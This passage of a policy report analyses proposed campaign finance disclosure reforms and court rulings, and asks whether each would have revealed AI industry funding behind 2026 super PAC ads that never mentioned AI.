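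Donors could also ask for an exemption by showing specific evidence that disclosure would expose them to serious threats, harassment or reprisals. Under the bill, criticism and social ostracism wouldn't count. The exemption would probably protect a targeted civil rights group, but not an investor worried about bad publicity.

The bill would also cover more messages because it applies to paid online material that promotes or attacks a candidate at any time, whether or not it asks for a vote. A nonprofit that spent enough on paying an influencer to praise a senator's record on drug prices would have to report it. Build American AI's posts about beating China would stay outside the rules because they named no candidate. A narrower bill that Representatives Mark Takano and André Carson introduced in June (U.S. House, 2026) targets paid influencer posts. It covers only communications that political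 committees pay for, so it would not apply to Build American AI, which is a nonprofit.

### Earlier reports of late donations

The SHINE Act deals with pop-up super PACs. It would require political committees to report within 48 hours any contribution of $1,000 or more received within 20 days of an election, according to Congressman Jason Crow's *Crow Introduces SHINE Act to Crack Down on Dark Money in Politics* (2026). Candidates' committees already face a similar rule.

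Before a general election, the bill would exactly fill the gap in reporting. The 2026 pre-election report covered donations up to October 14, and the bill would have covered the days after that. Before a primary, however, it could miss donations to committees that file monthly. Lead Left received its first money in May, so the bill would have exposed its funder before Pennsylvania's primary on May 19. But Lead Left had registered on April 24. If it had taken the money that day, 25 days before the primary, the bill would not have applied, and the donor would have appeared in the monthly report due on May 20, one day after the vote. Congress could close this gap by requiring a new committee's first report to cover everything it has received since it registered.

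The bill would have done little about the AI ads. Think Big's main donor was already public. Amodei's gift to Public First PAC, made in May and published on July 15, came too early for the 20-day period before the New York primary. The bill would have helped more in Illinois, where three AIPAC-funded super PACs spent millions in Democratic primaries and filings confirmed the connection only after the vote, according to HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026).

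HuffPost gives the bill little chance of becoming law quickly. It notes that a broader Democratic package failed under President Biden because two senators would not weaken the filibuster, the Senate rule that in practice requires 60 votes for most bills. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats would probably still need Republican votes and the president's signature, even with the seats they gained in November.

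House Republicans have their own transparency bill, aimed mainly at donations made in someone else's name. Congressman Steil's *Steil Introduces Comprehensive Campaign Finance Reforms* describes its rules against them, including a check that the name on a payment card matches the donor's. A committee sent the bill, recorded in the U.S. House's *Campaign Finance Transparency Act* (2026), to the full House in July. The bill would also require committees to report donors of any amount. None of these measures would have changed what viewers saw on the three ads, and the reporting change would expose small donors while leaving Public First Action's large ones private.

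### Admitting that the donors are secret

In 2014, Heather Gerken, then a law professor at Yale, and two colleagues proposed in *The Washington Post* that groups could keep their donors secret if every ad they paid for, directly or indirectly, included a notice that they don't disclose their donors.

This rule would probably have affected only one of the three ads. Jobs and Democracy PAC would have had to tell viewers that most of its money came from a group that does not disclose its donors. Think Big would not have needed a notice, because Leading the Future reports its donors. Lead Left probably would not have needed one either, because it eventually reported its only donor, unless the rule also covered donors who were still secret when the ad ran.

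The statement would therefore have put a warning on the ads of the network that favours AI regulation and left the other network's ads as they were, although AI was no more visible in those. The rule treats the two networks differently only because it is based on secrecy, and Public First Action is more secretive. In the experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, an article reporting that a group kept its donors secret weakened the ad more than a list of donors did, so the warning might also weaken an ad more than naming the donors would. That would give groups a reason to disclose, which was part of the proposal's appeal.

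The table shows what each reform would have added to the payer's name, which federal law already requires.

| Reform | Think Big's ad about ICE | Jobs and Democracy PAC's drug company ad | Lead Left's ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on SuperPACs Act, as its sponsors describe it | Leading the Future, Ron Conway | Public First Action, Public First PAC, one smaller donor | Conservative Americans PAC |
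| DISCLOSE Act, on the ad | Same two names | Same names, with up to two more small donors | Conservative Americans PAC |
| DISCLOSE Act, in reports | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, sooner than in 2026 | Public First Action's large donors, possibly without Anthropic | Conservative Americans PAC and its donors, before the vote |
| Washington State's rule | Adds Leading the Future's biggest donors | Adds Public First PAC's biggest donors | Adds Conservative Americans PAC's biggest donors |
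| Arizona's rule | Andreessen, Horowitz and one of the Brockmans | The original donors, unless they opted out | The original donors |
| SHINE Act | Nothing on the ad | Nothing on the ad | Nothing on the ad, but a report names the funder before the vote |
| Gerken's admission | Nothing | Most of the money comes from undisclosed donors | Probably nothing |

None of these reforms would have put the words "artificial intelligence" on the screen. Arizona's rule would have come closest to revealing the AI connection in Think Big's ads, because some viewers know who Andreessen is.

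### Public archives of ads

A public ad archive lets people see ads meant for other audiences. Google keeps one voluntarily, and Koltai used it to show that Leading the Future's two arms praised an opponent of the MAGA movement in Utah and a supporter of it in Texas. The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in 2017, would require the largest online platforms to keep public copies of the political ads they sell.

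Television stations already have to keep a public file on political advertising. For an ad about a national issue or a federal candidate, the file lists the sponsor, the sponsor's officers or directors, and the candidate or issue that the ad refers to, but it does not include the ad. For an AI industry ad that didn't mention AI, the file would list the ad's subject, such as immigration or a candidate's name, and nothing about AI.

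An archive could let a Texas Republican see the Utah ad as well and realise that loyalty to Trump was probably not the reason for the spending. A donor's name alone would not show this. But the two ads named different super PACs, so the viewer would have to know that the groups were related. An archive that grouped ads by original funder would solve this, but it would need the donor tracing that Arizona requires.

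Funders would adapt if contradictory messages became embarrassing. A network could run ads on subjects that appeal to voters in both parties, such as drug prices or local jobs. Voters would then find no contradiction in the ads and still no mention of AI. The archive would mostly help reporters and rival candidates, who have the time to compare hundreds of ads.

### What courts have allowed

Courts judge disclosure rules under a test called *exacting scrutiny*. The government must show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest, such as informing voters, and, since *Bonta*, that it is narrowly tailored to that interest. The main rulings on election ads show which features help a law survive.

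*Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021) concerned a Rhode Island law that requires groups spending on election ads to name their five biggest donors on the ad. The challengers argued that the list was unnecessary because the group's reports already named the donors. The First Circuit disagreed because a list on the ad helps voters judge an unfamiliar group without searching for the report. It also found the law narrow enough, partly because it applied only above certain amounts and let donors opt out of paying for election ads. This reasoning would support the donor lists in the Sunlight and DISCLOSE bills, and the opt-out resembles the DISCLOSE Act's exemption for donors who prohibit, in writing, the use of their money for election spending.

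*No on E v. Chiu* (2023) concerned a San Francisco rule that requires a campaign committee's ads to name its top three contributors of $5,000 or more and, if one of them is itself a committee, that committee's top two contributors. A committee opposing a housing measure complained that the names took up too much of its ads. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the rule, reasoning that voters may learn little from a committee's name if another vaguely named committee is funding it. Several judges objected when the court declined to rehear the case, arguing that the city was taking over too much of the speaker's own message. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

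San Francisco's rule would have added two of Leading the Future's donors to the ad about ICE. The objection about space is valid, because a 30-second ad would have to include the payer, two direct donors, two donors behind them and four amounts. Reading all that aloud could take a third of the ad. Courts are more likely to accept a written list that stays on screen than a long spoken one, and the DISCLOSE Act would let the shortest ads send viewers to a website instead.

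The Tenth Circuit ruled against Wyoming in *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023), after the state fined a gun rights group $500 for not reporting the donors behind a radio ad. The law covered contributions that "relate to" an ad, but the group pooled its donations in a general fund and could not tell which ones did. The court held that the law was not narrowly tailored as applied to the group, and suggested that *earmarking*, in which donors mark money for election ads, would be clearer. Two years later, the same court upheld New Mexico's rules, which let donors state in writing that their money may not be used for elections. A state can therefore require a nonprofit to disclose donors, but the law must make clear which ones.

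Five donors and two groups that spend on elections challenged Alaska's law. The Ninth Circuit let the rules stand, and Chief Circuit Judge Murguia wrote for the court that Alaska's voters had passed them to expose dark money. Opponents have since asked the Supreme Court to take up the issue, so federal lawmakers can't be sure that a rule like Alaska's or Arizona's would survive.

### Stating the payer's industry or purpose

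None of the current federal bills would show viewers which industry paid for an ad or what that industry wanted. Two state rules come closer. In Alaska, a group that gets more than half its money from outside the state must say on its ads that a majority of its contributions "came from outside the state of Alaska", according to *Alaska Ballot Measure Targets the True Sources of Dark Money*, a law firm's newsletter. Starting in the 1990s, California required ballot-measure committees to choose a name that identified the economic or other special interest of donors who gave $50,000 or more.

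A federal version of Alaska's label could read, "A majority of contributions to Think Big came from the AI industry." But the industry would be hard to define. A rule can sort donors by address, but an investor with holdings in forty companies doesn't belong to one industry. If the rule counted only people who work at companies that make AI, the ad would have carried no label. By the lower totals, Leading the Future's main donors gave $75 million, including $25 million from the Brockmans, so only a third of the money would have counted as AI industry money even if both Brockmans qualified.

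The rule could also count investors with large holdings in AI. That would include Andreessen and Horowitz, but the FEC would need to know what private funds own and how much of it is AI. Almost every large technology investor now owns some, so a low threshold would put the label on ads by people with no interest in AI policy, while a high one would be easy to avoid. A network could also take in enough unrelated money to keep the AI share of its funding at 49 percent.

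An industry label would also have been the same on opposing ads if the rule had counted everyone who works at an AI company and their money had made up most of both networks' budgets. Ads attacking Bores and ads defending him would both have carried the words "AI industry". Viewers would have learned what the fight was about, which the 2026 ads did not disclose, but not which side wanted state AI laws.

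A purpose label would have separated the two sides, but if officials wrote it, they would have to make political judgements about what each funder wanted, including funders they might dislike. Courts would probably be more hostile to that than to a list of names. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions, treating the notice as a government message that the centres were forced to deliver.

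The safest draft would require a super PAC to state its main policy goal in its own words when it registers with the FEC, and to repeat that sentence on each ad. The phrase "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" from Think Big's website, shown under the ad about ICE, would have been more informative to viewers than any donor list.

Groups would soon learn to write vaguer sentences. Think Big could have registered as a committee "supporting Democrats who deliver for working families", and nobody could have proved that false. One check would be to compare the sentence with the lobbying reports of the group's biggest funders, since companies that lobby Congress must already list the issues they lobby on. If a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz left out AI, the firm's reports could reveal the omission. But people who give in their own names, as the Brockmans did, often file no lobbying reports,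 so funders could avoid the check by giving personally.
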